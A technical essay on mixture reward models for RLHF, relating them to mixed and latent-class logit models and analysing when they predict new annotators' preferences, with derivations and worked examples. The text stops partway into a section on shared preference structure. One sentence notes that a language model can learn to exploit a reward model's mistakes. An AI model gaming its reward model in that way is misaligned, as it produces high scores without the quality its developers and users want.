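# Mixture reward models and the prediction of new annotators' preferences

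## Preference models with one reward function and with many

A reward model is a function, learned from people's judgements, that takes a prompt and a language model's response and scores how good the response is. Developers train language models to score highly on it. The usual kind has one reward function for everybody. A mixture reward model has several, or a distribution of them, to account for disagreement among the people who supply the judgements. Choice modellers, the economists and transport researchers who study how people pick among products or ways of travelling, have worked with both kinds for decades. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, review a series of studies in which mixtures fitted the data far better but predicted new choices no better. Whether mixtures of reward functions behave the same way depends on whose choices the model has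 to predict and what information about those people is available beforehand.

### From a comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL is just "Jacob Zuma". The response from GPT-4 gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and advice to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. The data point contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have wanted the right name, the fuller sentence or the caution. Another annotator may find the caution tiresome, though probably not enough to prefer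 the response with the wrong name.

Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the standard method, they first train a language model to imitate good demonstrations, then fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. A textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards, except that developers have to learn the reward model from people.

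The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. To learn from choices, it needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

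When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A response with a lead of one point has a probability of 0.73, and one with a lead of two points has 0.88. Because only the difference in reward matters, adding ten points to every response changes no prediction. The reward function is trained by maximising the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the observed choices.

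### The logit model under another name

Choice modellers derive the same formula from assumptions about utility. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), a standard textbook, defines a person's utility for an option as the sum of a part $V$ that the researcher can model and a part $\varepsilon$ that the researcher treats as random. The person chooses the option with the highest utility, so between two options they choose the first when $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$ is smaller than $V_1 - V_2$. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability that it falls below $V_1 - V_2$ is $\sigma(V_1 - V_2)$. Replacing $V$ with $r$ gives the Bradley–Terry model.

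With more than two options, the same assumptions give the general logit model, in which each option's probability is its $e^{V}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V}$ over all options. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) treats Bradley–Terry as the two-option case of the logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the standard reward model a binary logit.

The inputs to the utility do differ. A transport researcher writes $V = \beta \cdot a$, where $a$ lists a few measured attributes, such as price and travel time, and $\beta$ contains the weights a person puts on them. A reward model uses features that a neural network has extracted from the text, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. But its final layer also computes a weighted sum. As Liu and colleagues point out, if the features stay fixed, fitting the reward is a logistic regression on the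 difference between two responses' features, a method familiar to choice modellers.

### Letting tastes differ

Neither equation has a subscript for the annotator. Fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons gives a pooled reward model, which learns some compromise among the annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate utility function and defines the pooled model's target as the average of the annotators' probabilities of preferring one response to the other.

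Choice modellers have two standard ways of putting the person back in. Mixed logit lets the coefficients vary continuously across the population. If $d$ is the difference in attributes between two options and $f(\beta)$ the density of tastes, the probability of choosing the first is

$$P = \int \sigma(\beta \cdot d)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

Hole (2007) describes the mixed logit choice probability as an average of logit formulas, weighted by the density of $\beta$. The integral rarely has a closed form, so software draws many values of $\beta$ and averages the logit formula over them. Train (2012) dates the first applications to two 1980 studies of car demand and notes that the model became fully usable only once simulation became practical. With the right density, mixed logit can approximate any model in which people maximise a partly random utility.

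A latent class model replaces the density with a few types of person. Type $q$ has coefficients $\beta_q$ and makes up a share $\pi_q$ of the population, so that

$$P = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \pi_q\, \sigma(\beta_q \cdot d).$$

The shares may depend on a person's age, income or other characteristics. *AllotNet* (2026) applies such a model to judgements about humanitarian aid and notes that it is called a mixture of experts in machine learning. In both fields, the estimated distribution of tastes is called the mixing distribution, whether it is a density or a list of shares.

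A mixture reward model is the latent class formula with reward functions where the coefficients were:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(x,y_1,y_2), \qquad p_k(x,y_1,y_2) = \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and lets the weights $w_k$ vary with the prompt. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses mixed logit, in a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps one reward and multiplies the reward difference by a random positive number, so annotators agree on which response is better and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. Several reward functions allow a much wider range of disagreement.

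Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging rewards. Suppose two equally large groups of annotators compare the same two responses, and the reward difference is +4 for one group and −1 for the other. Their probabilities of choosing the first response are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the rewards first gives a difference of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. A pooled model can still fit this one pair by learning a difference of about 0.51, but it may not be able to fit several pairs at once. Its reward differences must add up, so the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C must equal the difference between A and C. The averaged choices of a divided population may not satisfy this constraint.

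Shen and colleagues prove that when the population is a mixture of groups, the loss of any single Bradley–Terry model has a lower bound that rises with the variance of the preference probabilities across groups. But a mixture model without information about an annotator's group can only average over the groups, so it also incurs loss from not having that information. How much a mixture gains over a single reward therefore depends on the information that comes with each comparison.

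Interest in models with several reward functions comes largely from pluralistic alignment, the project of building AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of one averaged set. Imai and colleagues object that under a pooled objective, common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones, so an improvement on average may hide a worse result for a small group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that a reward model fitted to the labels of an unrepresentative set of contractors optimises an implicit rule for combining their preferences, which differs from the preferences of society. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) considers giving every person a reward function cumbersome at scale and warns that it may reinforce people's biases. A moderate number of reward functions is a compromise. None of these reasons is about prediction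 as such. A developer might want several reward functions to see the disagreement or to protect a minority, even if they didn't improve predictions of anyone's next choice.

### Three prediction tasks and two forecasts

A seen annotator is one whose comparisons the developer used in training, and a new annotator is one whose comparisons the developer did not use. A person's history is whatever comparisons by that person are available when the model predicts the next one. Three tasks follow:

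- predicting a further comparison by a seen annotator;
- predicting a comparison by a new annotator of whom nothing is known;
- predicting a comparison by a new annotator who has already supplied a few.

For a new annotator without a history, a mixture's prediction is based only on its population weights. This unconditional forecast is the weighted average already given, $\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x,y_1,y_2)$, or the corresponding integral for a continuous mixing distribution.

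A history allows more, provided the model assumes that one set of tastes lies behind all of a person's choices. Let $H$ be the comparisons in the history and $p_k(t)$ the probability that reward function $k$ gives to the choice the person actually made in comparison $t$. Bayes' rule turns the population weights into weights for this person:

$$w_k(H) = \frac{w_k \prod_{t \in H} p_k(t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j \prod_{t \in H} p_j(t)} .$$

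The weights rise for reward functions that made the person's past choices likely and fall for the others. The conditional forecast is the same average as before, but with the new weights, $\sum_k w_k(H)\, p_k(x,y_1,y_2)$. The denominator of $w_k(H)$ is the probability of the whole history with the person's tastes held fixed. Choice modellers call this the panel likelihood when they use it to fit a model.

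Hess and van Cranenburgh give an example in which half the population picks the first of two options with probability 0.9, and the other half picks it with probability 0.1. The unconditional forecast that a new person will pick the first option is 0.5. If the person has picked it once, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the conditional forecast that they will pick it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After two such choices the forecast is 0.89, close to the 0.9 it would be if they were known to belong to the first group. If they have picked each option once, the forecast is 0.5.

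Tastes that vary continuously take more observed choices to estimate. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) simulated customers with known coefficients and measured how far each customer's estimate was from the true value. The average error was 0.8 with no observed choices, about 0.72 with one, around 0.45 with ten, 0.35 with twenty and 0.25 with fifty. These simulations used the true population distribution, so errors would be somewhat larger in a real application, where that distribution also has to be estimated.

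The type of person does not determine the type of forecast. Analysts can make unconditional forecasts for seen people, and Hess and van Cranenburgh say they usually do. They can also make a conditional forecast for a new annotator who has provided a few comparisons, without refitting the model. Reward modellers often use few-shot adaptation for such annotators instead, freezing the shared part of the model and fitting a small set of personal parameters to those comparisons.

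"Held out" can mean that researchers set aside some comparisons by people who also appear in training, or that they kept some people out of training. Revelt and Train did the former in their application to real households. Each customer made 8 to 12 choices among hypothetical electricity suppliers, and the last choice was used as the test. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) did the latter with a dataset of judgements of Reddit summaries. Half of its 40 annotators were unseen in training, and each of these supplied 50 comparisons for adaptation before the test, so the model had a fairly long history of each new annotator's choices. Papers don't always specify which kind of split they used. Imai and colleagues evaluate on 425 examples per dataset from "the held out test set", which could be either. A random split of comparisons puts most of the regular annotators in both training and test sets, so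 a good score on it is little evidence that a model can predict new annotators' preferences.

### Accuracy and the log score

Papers on reward models mostly report held-out accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model ranks the preferred response first. Choice modellers more often report the log score, the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choices people made. The log score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to both responses in every comparison scores −0.69.

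Accuracy depends only on which side of one half a probability falls, while the log score also penalises misplaced confidence. A model that always gives its predicted choice a probability of 0.6 and is right in 70 per cent of comparisons has a log score of −0.63. A model that always gives 0.99 and is right in 80 per cent is more accurate, but its log score is −0.93, worse than always giving both options 0.5, because each mistake lowers the score so much.

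A mixture can also improve the log score without changing accuracy. Multiplying a reward difference by a random positive number, as Imai and colleagues do, moves the predicted probability up or down but never across one half, so accuracy stays the same for a given reward function. A mixture of several reward functions with different rankings can change both accuracy and the log score. But if annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair, a model with no information about the annotator has an expected accuracy of at most 60 per cent on that pair, however well it estimates the split.

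Some studies use a third measure, the average probability a model gave to the actual choice, without taking the logarithm. It penalizes overconfidence less than the log score does. The bold model scores 0.79 on it and the cautious one 0.54. Hess and van Cranenburgh report both measures. In one of their case studies, a mixture did marginally better than the model without mixing on the log score but no better on the average probability.

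## The case that better fit describes only annotators already observed

When choice modellers have several choices from each person, they usually fit a mixture by maximising the panel likelihood, the probability of each person's whole sequence of choices. But they usually forecast single choices by people whose earlier choices they don't have. In the revised version of their paper, Hess and van Cranenburgh argue that this mismatch explains why mixtures fit so much better than they predict. Most of the gain in fit comes from reproducing how alike one person's choices are, which helps a forecaster only if some of that person's choices are available.

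### One product in two places

Suppose a mixture has $K$ reward functions with weights $w_k$, and an annotator has made $T$ comparisons. As before, $p_k(t)$ is the probability that reward function $k$ gives to the choice the annotator made in comparison $t$. The panel likelihood of this annotator's choices is

$$L^{P} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_k(t).$$

The single-choice likelihood treats each comparison as if a different, unknown person had made it:

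$$L^{S} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(t).$$

The two formulas differ only in the position of the product. In $L^P$ the product is inside the sum, so the annotator keeps one reward function through all $T$ comparisons and the model averages over reward functions last. In $L^S$ the product is outside the sum, so the model averages separately at each comparison. Mixed logit only replaces the sum with an integral. A pooled model has a single reward function with a weight of one, so its two likelihoods are equal and it is a fair benchmark for either formula.

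To compute $L^P$, a developer has to know which comparisons came from the same annotator. A developer who shuffles anonymous comparisons and trains on them one at a time maximises the single-choice likelihood, however many reward functions the model has.

### The panel likelihood as a record of forecasts

The panel likelihood looks like a measure of fit, but it is also a score for a series of predictions. Write $A_t$ for the panel likelihood of the first $t$ choices,

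$$A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{s=1}^{t} p_k(s), \qquad A_0 = 1.$$

Now forecast choice $t$ from the choices before it, $H_{t-1}$. Bayes' rule gives reward function $k$ the weight $w_k \prod_{s<t} p_k(s) / A_{t-1}$. Multiplying each weight by $p_k(t)$ and adding up gives the probability that the conditional forecast assigned to the choice the annotator then made:

$$q_t(H_{t-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(H_{t-1})\, p_k(t) = \frac{A_t}{A_{t-1}}.$$

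Multiply these ratios together for $t = 1, \dots, T$. Every $A_t$ between the first and the last appears once on top and once underneath, so all of them cancel and leave $A_T/A_0$, which is $L^P$. In logarithms,

$$\log L^{P} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_t(H_{t-1}).$$

The panel log-likelihood therefore equals the total log score of a forecaster who predicts each of the annotator's choices in turn, updating after each one. The forecaster makes only the first prediction without having seen any of that annotator's choices.

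The single-choice log-likelihood is a total log score too, for a forecaster who never updates. If $q_t = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(t)$ is the unconditional forecast, then $\log L^S = \sum_t \log q_t$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$C = \log L^{P} - \log L^{S} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \log \frac{q_t(H_{t-1})}{q_t}.$$

The term for the first choice drops out because both forecasters give that choice the same probability. Hess and van Cranenburgh call $C$ choice consistency. It measures how much better the model predicts each of a person's choices when given the earlier ones. Which choices count as earlier is arbitrary, because the product inside $L^P$ has the same value in any order. $C$ therefore reflects how much a person's choices resemble one another and doesn't imply that one influences the next.

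With two choices, the difference between the likelihoods themselves, $L^P - L^S$, equals the covariance of $p_k(1)$ and $p_k(2)$ across the reward functions. This covariance is positive when the reward functions that made the first choice likely also made the second likely.

The argument does not require the mixture to be a true description of the annotators. The identities hold for any number of reward functions and any mixing distribution. A richer mixture may give better unconditional forecasts, but it cannot make $C$ available to a forecaster without a history.

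### Two types of annotator

In the example of two equally common types, one picks option A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The predicted probability that a new person picks A is 0.5, and after they have picked A once, the probability that they pick it next time is 0.82. If everyone makes two choices, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 0.25 under the single-choice likelihood. Under the panel likelihood, AA and BB have a probability of 0.41 each, and AB and BA have 0.09 each.

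A person who repeats their first choice adds $\log(0.82/0.5) = 0.49$ to consistency, and one who switches adds $\log(0.18/0.5) = -1.02$. People repeat their choice 82 per cent of the time, so the expected consistency is 0.82 × 0.49 − 0.18 × 1.02, or about 0.22 nats per person (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For a thousand people, the mixture's log-likelihood is therefore about 220 higher than a pooled model's, an overwhelming difference by any conventional test of fit.

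The annotator types are real and the mixture describes them perfectly, but it predicts a new annotator's single choice no better than the pooled model does. The pooled model's forecast is 0.5 for everyone, and the mixture's is 0.5 for anyone without a history, so both have a log score of −0.69.

Longer sequences widen the gap. A third choice adds another 0.28 nats in expectation, and each further choice adds a little more than the one before, up to 0.37 nats, the expected gain from knowing the person's type. If the model is correct, the expected value of each term in $C$ is the mutual information between a choice and the ones before it. This expected value can't be negative, although the term for a particular person can be, and for a choice between two responses it can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

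The same example shows why annotator identifiers matter. If every annotator tossed a fair coin at every comparison, the anonymous data would look the same as with the two types, half A and half B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference on each pair of responses but not how much of the disagreement is lasting disagreement between people. Asking the same annotators the same question twice reveals that too. The rate at which two different annotators disagree exceeds the rate at which one annotator gives two different answers by half the variance of the annotators' average answers, when A counts as +1 and B as −1. With the two types, different annotators disagree 50 per cent of the time and the same annotator 18 per cent of the time, whereas with coin-tossers both figures are 50 per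 cent.

Even with repeats, an annotator who has no preference and picks at random because the form requires an answer looks like one with a noisy preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that only an option to abstain separates the two. Their experiments use synthetic data built to match the theorems, so they don't measure how much of the disagreement in real preference datasets is of each kind.

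*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has a related result for rewards. Without information about annotators, no M-estimator (the broad class of methods that includes maximum likelihood) can consistently estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies across annotators. Choice modellers sometimes estimate a spread of tastes from one choice per person, but they rely on the assumed shape of the model to do so. This is why Hess and van Cranenburgh call the heterogeneity weakly identified and say that estimating it takes large samples. Choice modellers also have measured attributes. A £4 fare difference is four times a £1 difference under any model, whereas a reward model has to learn reward differences from the same comparisons used to estimate how they vary.

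### What the gain in fit consists of

A real mixture has to be estimated, and the estimates depend on which likelihood the modeller maximises. Let $\theta_P$ be the estimates that maximise the panel likelihood and $\theta_S$ those that maximise the single-choice likelihood of the same mixture. Write $LL^P$ and $LL^S$ for the two log-likelihoods summed over everyone in the training data, and $LL^{pool}$ for the log-likelihood of the pooled model. The fit gain that papers usually report is $LL^P(\theta_P) - LL^{pool}$. Adding and subtracting $LL^S(\theta_P)$ splits it in two:

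$$\underbrace{LL^P(\theta_P) - LL^{pool}}_{\text{fit gain}} = \underbrace{LL^P(\theta_P) - LL^S(\theta_P)}_{\text{choice consistency } C} + \underbrace{LL^S(\theta_P) - LL^{pool}}_{\text{realised heterogeneity } R}.$$

Realised heterogeneity is how much better the fitted mixture predicts single choices by unknown people. It splits again, this time by way of the best score on single choices that the mixture could have achieved:

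$$R = \underbrace{\big[LL^S(\theta_S) - LL^{pool}\big]}_{\text{ceiling } H^*} - \underbrace{\big[LL^S(\theta_S) - LL^S(\theta_P)\big]}_{\text{given away, } E}.$$

So the fit gain is $C + H^* - E$. $H^*$ is the most that differences between people could contribute to predicting single choices, if the modeller estimated the mixture for that purpose. $E$ is how much accuracy on single choices the modeller loses by estimating the mixture on whole sequences instead. $E$ can't be negative, since $\theta_S$ is by definition the best estimate for predicting single choices. $H^*$ can't be negative either, as long as the pooled model is a special case of the mixture. But $H^* - E$ can be positive or negative.

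Checking a given model takes little work. After fitting the mixture on the panel likelihood, the modeller predicts every training choice again without using any history, and the total log score is $LL^S(\theta_P)$. Separating $H^*$ from $E$ requires a second estimation, but $C$ and $R$ don't need it. Hess and van Cranenburgh recommend reporting this score whenever a mixture is intended for forecasting. In their case studies on travel and vaccine choices, consistency made up more than 90 per cent of the fit gain in all fourteen mixtures.

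A mixture reward model trained on anonymous comparisons has the estimates $\theta_S$, and its training loss contains no consistency component, so its entire gain over a pooled model on the training data is $H^*$. That gain may be small, and some of it may be overfitting, but Hess and van Cranenburgh's objection to panel fit doesn't apply to it. The objection applies to models trained with annotator identifiers, through a panel likelihood or, more loosely, through separate parameters for each annotator, and these are the models that fit seen annotators best.

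### How the usable part can become negative

If the mixture is correct, $E$ is hardly a problem. Each person then has one stable set of tastes, drawn from a distribution of the assumed form, and both ways of estimating the mixture converge on that distribution as the data grow. Panel estimation has less error because it also uses how each person's choices resemble one another. A modeller who believed the model should therefore prefer the panel estimates even for predicting new annotators. Realised heterogeneity would be positive in a large sample, provided the differences between people change the probabilities of single choices, which they don't in the two-type example.

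The spread of the mixing distribution determines both the probabilities of single choices and how similar one person's choices are to each other. One spread can fit both if the model is correct, but if people's tastes are not stable or the distribution has the wrong shape, the spread that fits the similarity can give the wrong probabilities for single choices. The panel likelihood puts more weight on the similarity as each person makes more choices.

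Habit is the clearest case. A commuter may take the bus today because they took it yesterday, which makes their choices more alike than their tastes alone would. The mixture has no term for habit, so panel estimation overestimates how much tastes differ between people. Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of tastes can have the same effect, for example when more people have a strong and lasting preference for one option than the assumed distribution allows. When a person's tastes shift from one choice to the next, their choices are less alike, which lowers the estimated spread of tastes.

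Suppose, as an invented example, that single choices follow one logit formula exactly, so that a reward difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. Suppose also that each person's choices resemble one another for some reason other than stable tastes. A modeller fits two equally common types, one with 2 added to its reward difference in favour of a certain option and the other with 2 subtracted. These types can reproduce much of the resemblance. But for a new annotator facing a reward difference of 2, the mixture predicts the average of $\sigma(4)$ and $\sigma(0)$, which is 0.74 instead of the correct 0.88. Multiplying the original reward differences by about 1.6, with the shifts kept at 2, would restore the 0.88 but would then give 0.69 instead of 0.73 for a difference of 1. The ceiling $H^*$ is zero here because one logit already fits single choices perfectly.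 Any predictive accuracy lost through panel estimation therefore makes realised heterogeneity negative, even though the mixture could still fit the panel much better than the single logit.

Hess and van Cranenburgh give a general proof of a limited version of this claim. At the mixture that best fits single choices, the single-choice likelihood is at its maximum, so slightly stretching the distribution of tastes hardly changes it. The panel likelihood is the single-choice likelihood plus consistency, so near that point it rises or falls with consistency alone. If stretching raises the model's consistency, panel estimation will move away from the best single-choice fit. This local result gives the direction in which the panel likelihood improves, but it doesn't establish how far away the panel estimates end up or that every coefficient will have a wider spread.

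Overfitting does not explain the drop that Hess and van Cranenburgh describe, although Zhao and colleagues offered it in 2020 as the reason for mixed logit's poor predictions. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data, but scoring the same choices one at a time produces this drop even in the training data. In the two-type example, the whole gain vanishes even though nothing has been estimated and so nothing can be overfitted. Adding people to the training data would reduce overfitting, but it would not change the expected total for consistency, which depends on how many choices each person makes and how alike those choices are. Mixtures can also overfit, but that is a separate problem with its own remedies.

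A more flexible mixing distribution can correct a wrong assumption about how tastes are distributed across people, but it can't account for habit or shifting tastes, because no distribution of stable tastes produces them. Some models let tastes vary within a person, but Hess and van Cranenburgh cite a 2021 study by Krueger and colleagues in which such models predicted no better than ordinary mixed logit.

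It is unclear how closely annotators resemble commuters in this respect. Annotators get tired, learn the guidelines as they go and change their minds, which would make their comparisons less consistent than stable preferences imply. But a handful of reward functions can describe several hundred people only coarsely, so some error in the shape of the preference distribution seems hard to avoid. In theory, either kind of error can spoil predictions for new annotators, but the theory doesn't establish which matters more for reward models.

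### What a mixture can add without a history

The two-type example is extreme because knowing that the types exist does not improve the prediction of a single choice. Usually $H^*$ is positive. An unconditional forecast averages over people, and the averaged probabilities of a mixed population can have a pattern that no single reward function reproduces.

Two equally large groups of annotators might agree on which response is better but differ in how consistently they choose it. Suppose the scale that multiplies reward differences is 0.5 for one group and 2 for the other, similar to the random scale that Imai and colleagues use. At a reward difference of 1, the groups' probabilities of choosing the better response are 0.622 and 0.881, which average to 0.752. At a difference of 4, they are 0.881 and 0.9997, which average to 0.940. A pooled model with one scale can match the first average if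 the scale is 1.107, but at a difference of 4 it then predicts $\sigma(4.43)$, or 0.988. It therefore predicts that annotators will pick the worse response about once in 85 comparisons, while the actual rate is about once in 17.

| Reward difference | Mixture (true share) | One scale, matched at 1 | One scale, fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.685 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.957 |

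The mixture's advantage at a difference of 4 is 0.05 nats per comparison, with no gain in accuracy. The advantage shrinks when the pooled model is fitted by maximum likelihood to equal numbers of both kinds of comparison. The pooled model's scale is then about 0.78, as in the last column, and it loses only 0.007 nats per comparison on average. A neural reward model may lose even less because it can compress large differences, but it can't fit perfectly because reward differences are additive.

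Suppose four responses lie between a bad answer and a good one, and each step up is worth one point. The pooled model must have a reward difference of 1.107 at each of the five steps, or 5.54 in total. But annotators choose the good answer over the bad one 96 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of only 3.23.

The gain is larger when majority preferences form a cycle, and it shows up in accuracy. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no single ranking fits all three majority preferences, even though each annotator has a consistent ranking.

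A mixture with one reward function per group gives each majority choice a probability of 2/3. If the three pairs are equally common in the test, its accuracy is 2/3. A single reward function must rank the responses, and no ranking agrees with all three majorities. The order A, B, C is right two thirds of the time on A against B and on B against C, but only one third of the time on A against C. Its accuracy is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 5/9, and no other order does better. A pooled Bradley–Terry model gets its best log score, −0.69, by giving all three responses the same reward, while the mixture scores −0.64. Even so, without an annotator's history, the mixture falls well short of the perfect accuracy that knowing each annotator's ranking would allow.

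It is hard to say how common such circles are among real annotators. Liu, Long and their co-authors prove that one reward function can agree with every majority if and only if there is no circle, and that any circle of more than three responses contains a circle of three. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a circle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one circle approaches one. But that theorem assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a distribution that allows a lot of disagreement, and one circle among many responses may affect only a few pairs. No circle can appear in a dataset with only two responses per prompt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to the choices of language models, and explains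 their circular preferences as the result of mixing several rankings, none of which is circular.

Neither gain requires a mixture. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. Such a model doesn't score each response separately, so its predictions for different pairs don't have to add up, and majority preferences can be cyclic. With enough data it could learn the 2/3 probabilities, or the 0.752 and 0.940, without modeling annotator types. In these examples, the mixture does better than a pooled reward model because it doesn't give each response a single score.

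There is some evidence that developers can learn vote shares without knowing who voted. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains up to eight reward functions per dataset, each with a weighted vote for one response, so that the votes match the share of annotators on each side. On held-out prompts from four datasets, two to four reward functions had a lower squared error than any single deterministic reward could achieve. This is a weak comparison, because a deterministic reward predicts that everyone will choose the same response. On a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40, its squared error is at least 0.16, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model that gives the pair a probability of 0.6 has no error. The experiment shows that the shares are predictable, but not whether several reward functions predict them better than a single one used with its probabilities.

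### From the training sample to the history

Hess and van Cranenburgh's (2025) position was stricter at first. The October 2025 version of *Flexibility without foresight* held that mixtures bring no benefit in forecasting, except for further choices by people in the estimation sample. It treated new people as having no choice history. In a footnote, they conceded that an analyst could technically compute a conditional forecast for someone outside the sample whose choices were on record, and advised re-estimating the model with those choices included.

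The revision drops the restriction. For people excluded from estimation, it updates the forecasts on their own earlier choices without refitting anything, and the forecasts improve from the first observed choice. Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether or not the modeller used a person's choices to estimate the mixing distribution, so the benefit must depend on whether that person has a history of observed choices.

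The two versions also differ on how much modelling heterogeneity helps predict the choices of people outside the sample. In the 2025 version, Hess and van Cranenburgh fitted mixtures to single choices, but these barely beat the models without mixing and had trouble converging. They suggested that forecasters might do better to focus on measured differences between people, such as age and income. In the revision, the ceiling $H^*$ is positive for every mixture, and they advise forecasters to re-estimate the mixture on single choices where feasible.

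Under the revised position, the consistency a mixture reward model learned from other people helps it predict a new annotator's preferences once that annotator has supplied a few comparisons. But those comparisons only change the weights on reward functions the model already has. If the new annotator's preferences are unlike all of them, the model will give the most weight to the least bad one, and more comparisons will only increase that weight.

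## The case that shared preference structure carries over to new annotators

Most personalised reward models assume that people differ along a few common dimensions, such as how much they care about length, caution or warmth, rather than falling into a few fixed types. Someone unlike any annotator in the training data may still combine the same tastes in a new proportion. If so, a developer can learn the dimensions from all the annotators' comparisons together, then use only a handful of comparisons from a new annotator to place that person on them.

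### Choosing after the person is known

The basic argument for personalising comes from Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They describe a game in which a player picks one of two responses to a prompt, a random person from the population then judges the pick, and the player wins if that person prefers it. Let $z(h)$ be the probability that person $h$ prefers the first response. A player who has to pick before knowing the person should always pick the response with the higher average, and wins with probability

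$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}\,z(h),\; 1-\mathbb{E}\,z(h)\big).$$

A player who picks after learning who the person is wins with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max\big(z(h),\; 1-z(h)\big),$$

which is never lower. If 51 per cent of people always prefer the first response and 49 per cent always prefer the second, knowing the person raises the chance of winning from 0.51 to 1. Picking each response in proportion to its popularity, so that both groups sometimes get their way, wins only about half the time.

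There is a gain only if people tend to prefer different responses. Suppose half the population prefers the first response with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6. Both players then pick the first response every time and win 75 per cent of their games, even though the two halves differ a good deal.

The inequality also assumes that the player knows each person's probabilities exactly, whereas a developer has a few comparisons at most. In the earlier example of two equally common types, the best guess about a person's choice is right half the time without a history, 82 per cent of the time after one observed choice, and never more than 90 per cent of the time. The inequality gives that upper limit, but only experiments can show how close a few comparisons come to it.

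Barreto and colleagues distinguish two goals. Intra-user generalisation means predicting preferences over new prompts and responses for annotators in the training data. Inter-user generalisation means predicting them for anyone in the population. They argue that a pooled model achieves neither, because its predictions ignore who is choosing. This is a strict standard, since a pooled model still makes a prediction for every new annotator, and that prediction may be good. Their own model receives some comparisons from each new annotator before the test, so their results on inter-user generalisation concern new annotators whose preferences have already been sampled.

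### Why a few comparisons could be enough

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows its reasoning from recommender systems. Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for every annotator and a column for every response. Each annotator has compared only a tiny fraction of the responses, so almost all of the table is blank. But if every row is a weighted combination of the same few basic rows, a developer can fill in the blanks by using everybody's comparisons to estimate the basic rows and a short list of weights for each annotator.

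Sharing reward functions across annotators greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. A model that gives each of 1,000 annotators a separate weight on each of 4,096 features has about 4.1 million personal parameters. A model with five shared reward functions built on the same features has 20,480 shared parameters and 5,000 personal ones, and each new annotator adds only five.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, prove a version of this claim for a simplified form of their model. Let $D$ be the number of features, $K$ the number of prototypes (typical annotators) in the model, $N$ the number of seen annotators and $m$ the number of comparisons from each person. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the model's excess error on new annotators is at most

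$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

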